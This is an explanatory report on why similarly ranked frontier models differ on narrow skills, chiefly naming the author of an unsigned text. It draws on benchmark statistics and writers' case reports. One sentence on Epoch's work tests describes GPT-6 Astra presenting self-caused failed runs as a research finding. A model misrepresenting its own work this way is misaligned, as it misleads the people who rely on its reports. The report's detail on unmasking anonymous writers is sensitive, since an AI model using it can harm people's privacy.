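# Why similarly capable frontier models differ sharply on narrow latent skills

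## What "similarly capable" and "latent skill" mean

Language models that rank side by side on benchmarks can differ in whether they correctly identify who wrote a text. According to *Opus 4.7* (2026), a note from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied for first place in general ability on 17 April 2026. Yet in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the author of an unpublished draft, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other people.

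Piper did not record the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, but we can reasonably assume that these were the models in the tie. The puzzle matters to developers and governments that test models for dangerous abilities, as well as to writers with unsigned drafts. Testers may be tempted to apply one model's results to another with about the same general score. Whether that is safe depends on how much two such models can differ on a single skill, and why.

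### How a model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The largest models have more than a trillion of them. A model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The weights start out random, and developers then adjust them in stages.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer collects text, much of it from the web, strips out junk and duplicates, and decides how much of each source to use. Those proportions are the data mixture. A training program then runs through the text, often trillions of tokens of it, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that really follows, and nudges the weights so that the right token becomes more probable. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language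 Models*, writes the quantity that training pushes up as

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the weights. The formula contains no term for facts or for authors. But a model whose weights hold the name of Norway's capital will do better on sentences about Oslo, and something similar goes for writers. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that who is writing is the strongest clue to which words come next, so that a model picks up the ability to tell writers apart as a by-product of learning to predict. This is plausible, and it explains why every language model might have some of the skill. It does not explain why one model would have much more of it than another.

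A pretrained model continues text but is poor at answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it further on sample answers, on pairs of answers where people or another model preferred one, and on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. The model learns to follow instructions, reason before answering, decline some requests and admit uncertainty. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called mid-training, which *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a way to strengthen chosen abilities while keeping the general ones.

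Van Duijn and colleagues treat it as an open question whether knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, with post-training only providing a good way to access it. They also describe an "alignment tax", in which training a model to be safe and helpful can make it worse at other things, including factual recall.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without search, tools or supplied documents. A model with a search engine can identify a text's author by looking up a sentence and finding the page it came from, which reveals nothing about the weights. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, therefore tested author identification (naming the person who wrote a text from the text alone) using parametric knowledge, with no web access and no list of candidates.

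### One number for general ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers a small range of abilities and no longer separates the best models once they get nearly everything right. Testing groups therefore combine many results into a general capability score. Epoch AI, a research group, combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* is a weighted average of nine evaluations.

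Two models are similarly capable when their general capability scores are nearly equal. The phrase means little without an index and a date. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...* reported that the top score fell from 73 to about 50 when Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0 of its index. The score fell because the company had changed the tests. A score also applies only to a particular setting of a model. GPT-5.2 scored 50 at its highest level of reasoning effort, so that score doesn't measure its capability at lower levels.

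### Skills that nobody advertised

A narrow latent skill is a specific ability that the developer did not announce as a goal and that shows only when someone tests for it. Examples include naming the author of an unsigned text and recalling who played at a small concert hall thirty years ago.

Researchers also use "latent" in a different sense. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent only if prompting or directly adjusting the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if only explicit training would supply it. In this report, a skill is latent if nobody has looked for it, so a model may show it the first time somebody asks.

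A model can answer one question correctly by luck, so *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a capability as present only if average performance over many similar questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. The baseline depends on the task. Guessing gives 25% on a question with four options but close to 0% when a model must name an author without a list of candidates, so even a modest success rate on the second task can be impressive. A single failure doesn't show that a skill is missing, because it may come from an accident of generation, an ambiguous question or a mistake in reading the model's answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failure as an observation, not a diagnosis.

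### Measuring a gap

Percentages are a poor ruler for comparing gaps. A model that goes from 90% to 99% has cut its errors from ten in a hundred to one. A model that goes from 1% to 10% gets ten times as many answers right. Going from 50% to 59% is a modest gain by either measure, yet all of these are gaps of nine points. The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), separates them:

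| From | To | Gap in percentage points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 9 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 | 2.40 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 2.40 |

A gap of 0.69 logits means that the odds of a right answer double. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no logit, so a common fix is to add half a success and half a failure before calculating. Luck also matters more near the ends of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, getting two right instead of one moves the logit by 0.70, while getting 51 right instead of 50 moves it by 0.04. A big logit gap between two models that both score near zero is therefore reliable only if the test is long.

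The same scale gives a way to say how unusual a result is. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve from the general score to the expected result. If such a curve runs from 0% to 100%, it becomes a straight line in logits. For a model with general capability score C and a proportion p of right answers on some skill, the skill residual is then

r = logit(p) − (a + b·C)

where a and b describe the line for that skill. If the general score predicts 20% and the model gets 50%, the residual is 1.39, or odds four times as good as expected. When two models have the same general score, the term in brackets is the same for both and cancels, so the gap between their residuals is just the gap between their logits. Measuring how far apart two tied models are does not require the line. Deciding which of the two is the odd one does.

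### What a low result can mean

A model's consistent failure on a fair test can still have several explanations, which an invented example helps distinguish. Marta Lindqvist wrote a weekly column about canal boats for a regional newspaper for ten years. Three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have equal general scores. A tester shows each model twenty unpublished paragraphs by Lindqvist, one at a time, and asks who wrote each. None of the models names her for any paragraph.

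Alder never learned the name, because the newspaper's archive is behind a paywall and Alder's developer did not obtain it. No prompt or amount of extra reasoning will produce the name, except by luck.

Birch learned the columnist's writing but cannot use it to identify the author of a new paragraph. All ten years of columns were in its training data, and if the tester pastes in most of an old column, Birch supplies the ending and the byline. Shown only a new paragraph, it names a better-known nature writer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for facts, between storing and knowing. A model has stored a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context that closely resembles the original source. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly in more than half of repeated attempts, under every wording tested and in both directions,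 such as from a band to a concert hall and the reverse. Ordinary accuracy scores don't separate facts a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but cannot recall (lost keys). The test applies only roughly to authorship, because a writing style has no single missing word for a model to fill in.

Cedar can identify the person, but its post-training taught it not to speculate about who private people are, so it declines twenty times. When asked to pick from four names, it chooses Lindqvist nearly every time. *Truesight* recommends this kind of forced choice, or checking the probability the model assigns to each option, for skills that politeness may hide. But picking a name from a list is easier than producing it, so Birch might pass as well. A pass shows that a model has some of the skill, but not what kept it hidden.

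Abstention, meaning either declining or saying "I don't know", is harder to interpret than Cedar's case suggests. Alder could say "I don't know" and be right. A model with a weak but real hunch could also say it, because post-training taught it to abstain below some level of confidence.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By this account, Cedar has the skill and Alder lacks it. Birch is harder to classify because it tries and gets the answer wrong, but might get it right with more time to reason. For anyone concerned with risk, Birch belongs nearer to Cedar, because a user more persistent than the tester could get the right answer from either of them, while nobody could get it from Alder without giving it more training or the documents themselves.

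### Candidate causes

Seven things could make two similarly capable models differ on a skill:

- Data mixture: one developer gave more weight to the kinds of source that teach it.
- Exposure: one model's training data held more text by or about the particular person or fact.
- Model size: a model with more weights has room for more rare facts.
- Post-training: later training sharpened the skill, weakened it or taught the model to decline.
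- Elicitation: the testers' prompts, reasoning effort, tools or fine-tuning brought out more of one model's ability than of the other's.
- Chance in training: random starting weights and a random order of data sent two training runs different ways.
- Measurement error: too few questions, a wrong answer key or a misread reply produced a gap that does not exist.

These do not match the three explanations one to one. A model with no exposure to the columns would be an Alder, but one with slight exposure could be a Birch, with the columns in its weights but too faint to surface. Data mixture and exposure overlap but differ, since two developers can devote the same share of their data to newspapers and have different newspapers. Measurement error is the explanation to rule out first, because the others are unnecessary if it accounts for the gap.

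### Why outsiders cannot simply check

The direct way to find the cause would be to retrain a model with one thing changed. Another way would be to count how often Lindqvist's name appears in each training set. Outsiders can do neither for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Pretraining a large commercial model may take months, and van Duijn and colleagues note that companies' technical reports often omit the data recipe and architecture for commercial reasons. Existing tools can count phrases in open collections of training text, but Desai and colleagues could not run them on frontier models' training data because it is closed.

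Disclosure has not been improving. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they publish, found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most opaque about training data and training compute. Some of that fall may be due to the project making several of its criteria stricter that year. Still, the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists six companies, including Google and OpenAI, that earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size. Outsiders therefore have to guess even the size of those companies' models, which sounds like the easiest cause to check. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) suggests that regulation has not made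 the training data public either.

That leaves several kinds of indirect evidence. Benchmark statistics cover many models and can show how much of a result general ability fails to predict, but only for skills that have benchmarks. Case reports like Piper's concern the frontier models in question and appear soon after a release, but they rest on a handful of texts. Comparing deployed models on thousands of items can measure the size of a gap but cannot isolate its cause, because the models differ in data, size and post-training all at once. Training experiments do change one thing at a time, but they use models with public data and methods, such as Pythia and OLMo, which are far smaller than frontier models. If small models learn to name an author only after enough exposure, and deployed models do better on authors who have published more, the two findings together make exposure a plausible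 cause of the gap, though neither would be enough alone.

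## What equal benchmark scores leave unmeasured

Benchmark statistics are the broadest of these kinds of evidence, covering dozens of tests and well over a hundred models. They give a first idea of how large skill residuals tend to be.

### One curve for each benchmark

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind the ECI:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

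C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep when the tasks are about equally hard, because scores rise quickly once a model is capable enough to do them. Scores rise more slowly when the tasks range from easy to very hard.

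Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusted these values until the predictions came as close as possible to 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only a fifth of the possible pairings, but two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models tested on both of their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and for the published index Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

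In logits, the predicted score is the straight line α_b·C_m − α_b·D_b, where C_m is the model's capability and D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Skill residuals are deviations from this line. Two models with equal C get the same prediction on every benchmark. The formula cannot represent a model that is strong at code and weak at images, so any real gap between two tied models is residual. Near-ties are common. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, at a time when the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year.

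On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation among models, leaving 19% in the residuals. On those with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 71%. The predictions were fitted to these same scores, so they would probably match new scores a little less well.

The 81% figure comes from models ranging from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, so it is a weaker guide to differences between models of similar capability. In the same way, height predicts vocabulary well among children aged four to sixteen but is nearly useless among ten-year-olds. Suppose that scores on a benchmark vary across all models with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If the general score explains 81% of that variation, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the gap between two models with the same general score has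 a standard deviation of about 15 points.

Some residuals follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things.

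### A second dimension, and whose models it separates

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns systematically. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

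The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, taking each model's best result across its reasoning settings. It converted the scores to logits and filled in missing ones from the five most similar models, giving closer models more weight.

The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. So this component again reflects general capability. Epoch AI compared the size of each later component with what random data of the same shape would give. The second component was borderline, and the rest were no larger than expected by chance.

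That second component gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised it at once as "Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, so the component may distinguish Claude from OpenAI's models more than from other models in general. Successive Claude models also share much of their developer's approach, so five of them are weaker evidence than five unrelated models would be.

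General capability explains half the variance here, well below 81%, probably partly because newer benchmarks and well-tested models cover a narrower range of ability, which leaves it less to explain. Filling in missing scores from similar models raises the share it explains, because this makes models look more alike than they may be.

A bigger limitation for narrow latent skills is that a principal component has to show up across several benchmarks at once. If one model has a talent that only one benchmark detects, the analysis will treat it much like noise, and the talent cannot appear at all if no benchmark tests for it. Every model could therefore have dozens of peculiar strengths even though no component beyond the second stands out.

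### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why one dimension captures so much. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work, and these rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to improve them all.

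AI history has examples of both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict fairly raw web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

The large first component is weak evidence for the deep world, because scores would rise together in either world. Stronger evidence would be a skill that improved along with the rest even though nobody had worked on it.

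The Claude component is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But a deep ability with a little specialisation would produce the same pattern. Epoch AI gives more weight to the money that developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries, since they would have little reason to buy it if general ability were enough to improve performance in every industry. This evidence is still indirect, because training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance on others.

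Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software has lasted through most generations, while its deficit in mathematics may be shrinking. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general score. This would support the contingent reading if Anthropic closed the gap by training harder on mathematics, and the deep reading if the gap closed while Anthropic was focused on code. Outsiders can't tell which happened, so the newer data doesn't settle the matter.

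Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure no model trained on it, and see whether results follow general capability. One obstacle it points out is that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training. Another is that well-known benchmarks are not a fair sample, because benchmarks tend to attract attention when the top models do badly on them.

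A narrow latent skill is nearly suitable for this test because no developer announced it as a goal. Models tied on the index should be about equally good at author identification in the deep world. In the contingent world, their performance would depend on what they happened to learn from their developers' data, so the tie would be little help in predicting it. For skills that rest on particular names or facts, the contingent reading seems safer because, as with Alder, a model cannot use reasoning to produce a name it never came across.

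### The same pair on different yardsticks

Epoch AI now also calculates index scores for single domains. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. The five-point difference is a skill residual, measured in index points.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. GPT-6 Astra is therefore two points ahead overall but three behind in software engineering, a five-point difference relative to their overall scores.

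Five points is about three months of progress at the frontier, which is noticeable but not dramatic. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 1.6 points a month.

A domain score is an average over several benchmarks, so models can differ much more on single skills than on domain scores. If ten skills in a domain had independent residuals with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the standard deviation of their average would be only 0.16.

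The scores also shift. *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October put Fable 5.1 at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and the 11 November issue put GPT-6 Astra at 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). By the second issue, Epoch AI had adopted a new statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. For GPT-6 Astra, it is 72% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% against Fable 5.1. Of those two models, only Claude Opus 5.5 could reasonably pass as similar in capability to GPT-6 Astra, yet Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra in software engineering in Lee's breakdown.

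Epoch AI has also given models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders applied the standards that Epoch AI has for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average, even though GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly ahead on the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the employee standard.

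A lead on the index might not carry over, partly because benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. In the October round, models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that call for judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An index built mostly from checkable tasks could easily miss a difference in that sort of judgment. Developers also sometimes train towards benchmarks, and if one does so more than another, a tie on the index will overstate its model's relative ability.

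The tie at 65% is also imprecise, because the October round had only 11 tasks. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 7.5 points, and the tie would be compatible with a real difference of up to about 15 points in either direction.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They also found it bad at software engineering, so a different group's test showed the same weakness that Lee saw in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra.

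### When equal totals come from different tasks

Two models can also get the same total on a benchmark by solving different tasks. An appendix to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares pairs of entries on SWE-bench task by task. Two versions of the coding model Devstral each fixed about 53% of the bugs, but on 25% of the tasks one succeeded and the other failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both fixed about 77%, and their results differed on 12% of the tasks.

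Most of the 25% disagreement between the Devstral models might not reflect a difference in skills. The same appendix compares two entries that both used GPT-5 mini but had different scaffolds, the software through which a model runs commands and edits files. Their results differed on 20% of the tasks.

KWBench has 223 problems from professional work, such as acquisitions and corporate strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 and GPT-5.4 passed 47, but only 26 were the same, which is 32% of the 82 that at least one of them passed. KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks* argues that noise would have produced a high overlap, so the low overlap must reflect real differences in expertise.

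Noise lowers the overlap between the sets of tasks that two runs pass. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks within its reach, it will pass about 50 of them in each run. Over two runs, it will pass about 25 tasks both times and about 75 at least once, an overlap of 33%. Two runs of the same model can therefore overlap as little as the two models compared on KWBench.

The scoring rule makes such chance differences more likely, because failing a single mandatory criterion sets the score for the whole task to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 failed exactly one mandatory criterion on 55 tasks. Some of the differences between models are probably real, since different companies trained them on different data, but KWBench reports no repeated runs that would show how many.

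Repeated runs can show whether two models differ in their chances of solving a task or disagree only because results vary from run to run. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two models' chances of solving the task. One run of each will disagree with probability q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁). Two runs of the first model will disagree with probability 2q₁(1 − q₁), and two runs of the second with probability 2q₂(1 − q₂). Subtracting the average of these two self-disagreement rates from the disagreement rate between the models gives exactly (q₁ − q₂)².

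If two models disagree on 25% of tasks and each disagrees with itself on 20%, the remaining 5% is the average squared difference between their chances of success. Those chances therefore typically differ by about 22 percentage points per task. If each model disagreed with itself on 25%, their chances of success would be the same on every task. Self-disagreement can be substantial. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tested models on GPQA questions using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples for each set, and the models changed their answer at least once on a large share of the questions.

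Noise also affects total scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of neighbouring entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, spread over 8.8 percentage points, and found no difference statistically distinguishable from zero, even with 500 tasks. Scaffolds also affect the totals. In one comparison, switching scaffolds changed the gap between two models by 15 points.

*RealSWE* (2026) rewrote software tasks as the sparse requests that real users make. Four models that had scored within 1.7 points of each other then spread out to 3.3 points. Their similar scores may have hidden a difference in how well they handle vague instructions, but a shift of that size could also be luck, so it is hard to conclude much from the result.

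### The largest of forty gaps

Even a gap that persists across repeated runs may be unremarkable, because people notice the biggest gaps and forget the rest. As an example, we can compare two models with equal general scores on 40 skills and assume that each model's residual on each skill is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits.

On any one skill, the gap between the models then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 logits. Half of the gaps will be smaller than 0.48 logits, which is the difference between 50% and 62%. But the largest of 40 such gaps will average about 2.4 standard deviations, or 1.7 logits, even if nothing distinguishes that skill from the others. A gap of that size puts one model at 50% and the other at about 85%.

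The gap still has causes, such as more text of the right kind in one model's training data. But these are ordinary causes that push every skill up or down a little, and searching through 40 skills turned up one where they happened to add up to a large gap. A gap of 1.7 logits or more would occur in about one in 60 comparisons for a skill chosen in advance, but at least one of 40 skills would show a gap that large about half the time.

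The spread of 0.5 logits is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed standard deviation of each model's residuals | Median gap | Largest of 40 gaps, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 logits | 50% against 56% | 50% against 70% |
| 0.5 logits | 50% against 62% | 50% against 85% |
| 1.0 logit | 50% against 72% | 50% against 97% |

The number of skills matters less. With 400 skills instead of 40, the largest gap in the middle row grows only to about 2.2 logits, such as 50% against 90%. Smaller gaps are common. With a spread of 0.5, about one comparison in five would show a gap of at least 0.9 logits, such as 50% against 71%.

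The other assumptions could make the table's largest gap too big or too small. Related skills tend to be correlated, so 40 skills may amount to 15 independent ones, which would make the largest gap smaller. A skill that depends on a particular set of documents may not follow a normal distribution. If one developer had the documents and the other did not, the gap could be far larger than the table shows.

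The calculation so far assumes that every skill is measured perfectly. On a 20-question test, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% varies by about 0.45 logits by chance, nearly as much as the assumed spread of real residuals. If two identical models took 40 tests of that length, the largest gap between their scores would be about 1.5 logits.

A second test on the same skill separates luck from a real residual, because only the residual carries over. With real residuals of 0.5 logits and 20 questions per skill, the largest gap in the first round would be about 2.3 logits, or 50% against 91%. The expected gap on retesting that skill is about 1.3 logits, or 50% against 78%. The second test needs new questions. Repeating the same 20 averages out the luck of each answer, but if those questions happened to suit one of the models, they will suit it again. With 500 questions per skill,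 luck contributes less than 0.1 logits, so the second result should be close to the first.

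## Case reports: writers who asked models to name them

In the first week after a release, before anyone has 500 questions ready, writers publish reports of pasting in something of their own and asking a model who wrote it.

Kelsey Piper's April 2026 report is the best known. Piper tests each new model on unpublished drafts, and according to FlowingData, Claude Opus 4.7 was the first to name the right author every time. The account in The Argument covers five texts. The first is 125 words from a draft column about *Servant of the People*, a Ukrainian television comedy. The others are mostly further from Piper's published work, and one, a college essay, is 15 years old.

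| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft column | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Progress report on a student's writing | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay | Piper | Piper | not reported |

Claude got all five right and ChatGPT got two, so ChatGPT evidently had some of the skill. Claude's lead is 2.7 logits after adding half a success and half a failure to each model's total. That would be a very large gap, but the standard error is about 1.7 logits. The two models differed on only three texts, and if they were equally good, Claude would still win all three one time in eight.

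The essay is also the weakest of the five cases. Claude needed a longer prompt before it would identify a student applying to college, and Piper concedes that the essay's subject, competitive debate, may have been a clue. The film review is more interesting because Claude Opus 4.6 had attributed it to another writer, Elizabeth Sandifer, a week earlier.

### Leaks from the account

A chat app can send a model more than what the user typed. Piper had memory switched off and used incognito mode. A friend got the same result on a different computer, and Piper got it again through the API, which lets programs call a model directly. The API check is the strongest because an API request contains nothing about the caller unless the caller includes it.

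Such precautions matter because information saved in a user's account can affect the model's answer. One reader of the article tried to reproduce the result and kept getting Scott Alexander and Matt Yglesias, then noticed that most of the names Claude gave were on a list of writers in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Leaked information can also produce a false success. Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written.

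### Is Piper simply a likely guess?

Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and Claude could not name them. But when given one friend's messages from a Discord channel, it named two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. Given more passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from their circle.

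A reader of the article suggested a more mundane explanation. Piper is known for asking models to guess who wrote a text, and some of those earlier tests may be in the training data. Few other people do this, so a model asked to name an author might guess Piper first.

This has some basis, since another person pasted in their own blog post and Claude confidently attributed it to Piper. How much it matters depends on how often Claude names Piper for texts by other people. If the rate were 30%, five correct guesses in a row would happen by luck about once in 400 attempts, and if it were 70%, about once in six. Piper didn't measure this rate. It is probably nowhere near 70%, since people who reported wrong guesses mostly got other names, but correctly naming Piper is still weaker evidence than correctly naming a writer who isn't known as a frequent wrong guess.

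In an older test, someone with access to the base version of GPT-4, meaning the model before post-training, gave it a forum comment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, followed by the words "comment by". The model gave Gwern's name a probability of about 92%. Gwern was an easy target, having posted more than 11,000 comments on that forum. The tester also ran the right control, a comment by the AI researcher Beth Barnes from the same discussion, and the model gave her name a probability of only about 6%.

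The model had picked up information about both writers. Gwern's name was about 35 times as probable after Gwern's comment as after Barnes's, so the 92% was not simply a tendency to expect Gwern everywhere. Barnes's name was about 1,100 times as probable after Barnes's own comment as after someone else's, but a tester who looked only at the model's top answer would have counted Barnes as a failure.

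The same tester tried davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff. It assigned 66 times less probability to Gwern's name and 576 times less to Barnes's than the stronger model did. This is consistent with model size being a cause, although the two models may have differed in other ways. Someone else asked the public version of GPT-4 ten times who wrote Gwern's comment, and every answer was correct. So the skill existed years before Opus 4.7, at least for the easiest targets.

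### Other writers and other models

Some months before Piper's test, the blogger Dynomight asked ten models who had written a post that was not yet online. Only Claude 4.5 Opus and Kimi K2 answered correctly. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. Five of the other eight models named Scott Alexander. One of those five was GPT-5.2, which was among the most capable models overall at the time.

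Dynomight then ran the test again, adding that the author was not Scott Alexander. Claude was right again, but Kimi K2 answered with the single letter "A", which makes its earlier correct answer much less convincing than Claude's. The other eight were still wrong, and several still named Alexander.

One more model, the base version of Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, gave a reader the right answer but spelled the name with a long row of i's. Dynomight strongly suspects that the spelling came from a subscription form that used to be on the blog. If so, the misspelling is rare evidence of what a model saw in training, because it points to a particular page in the training data. Meta's newer Llama 4 Maverick was one of the models that named Alexander.

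Megan McArdle, a columnist at the Washington Post, looked for the shortest passage of her writing that Opus 4.7 could identify as hers. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the results: 1,441 words for an unpublished romance novel, 1,132 for an unpublished science fiction novel, and as few as 124 for a eulogy for her mother. McArdle has no reputation for testing models this way, so the model is less likely to have named her just because she was a likely guess. The lengths are less informative, because searching for the shortest success favours lucky passages and McArdle had removed only the most specific biographical details from the eulogy.

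Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers replicated Piper's finding with part of a book from 2019. His test differs from Piper's because the book may well have been in the training data, so Claude could have recalled the passage without recognising the style.

Less famous people posted their own attempts on online forums, with mixed results. One very minor online writer typed two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject the writer had hardly mentioned in public, and Opus 4.7 reliably named the writer. It also recognised another person's unpublished fiction, even though a language model had written about 40% of it. But it couldn't name either academic in an old, unpublished exchange. When one of them let it search the web, it found that person's name after 26 searches, so this result is little evidence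 of its parametric knowledge.

### Style or subject

Several testers concluded that Claude was matching topics rather than style. It correctly named one tester as the writer of four texts and failed on four others. The four it got right were close to the subjects the tester was publicly known for, but the four it got wrong sounded just as much like the tester's usual writing. The model attributed another writer's unpublished fiction to the novelists Greg Egan and China Miéville, but correctly attributed the same writer's unpublished blog posts about those pieces. If only style mattered, the fiction should have been easier to attribute than it was.

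Subject matter can't fully explain these results either, because models identified the writers of the jiu-jitsu paragraphs and McArdle's romance novel despite their subjects. Desai and colleagues tested how much subject matter reveals in research papers. Given five keywords about a paper's topic and asked for two researchers who work on it, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 12% of the papers. Given the full text, it named one for 76%. Style doesn't account for all of the difference, because a full text also contains arguments, references and favourite examples.

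The models' own explanations don't help much. Claude justified one answer by saying that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement, famously love the film Piper had reviewed. Piper doubts that they do, and thinks models make up such reasons after answering.

### Who reports, and how often they ask

Most people who run these tests are journalists and bloggers, whose writing is unusually common in training data. They also have more to write about when a model names them correctly. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, a list of links on Gwern's website, has four entries about Opus 4.7, all with titles that describe a success. Piper wrote in a November follow-up that "not everyone should consider themselves deanonymized yet" (quoted in Weinberg, 2026, *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*).

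Case reports therefore can't give a success rate for writers in general, and can barely give one for a single writer. Even if Piper's five texts were a fair sample of Piper's writing, five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. Desai and colleagues found that rates on large samples depend heavily on who the writers are.

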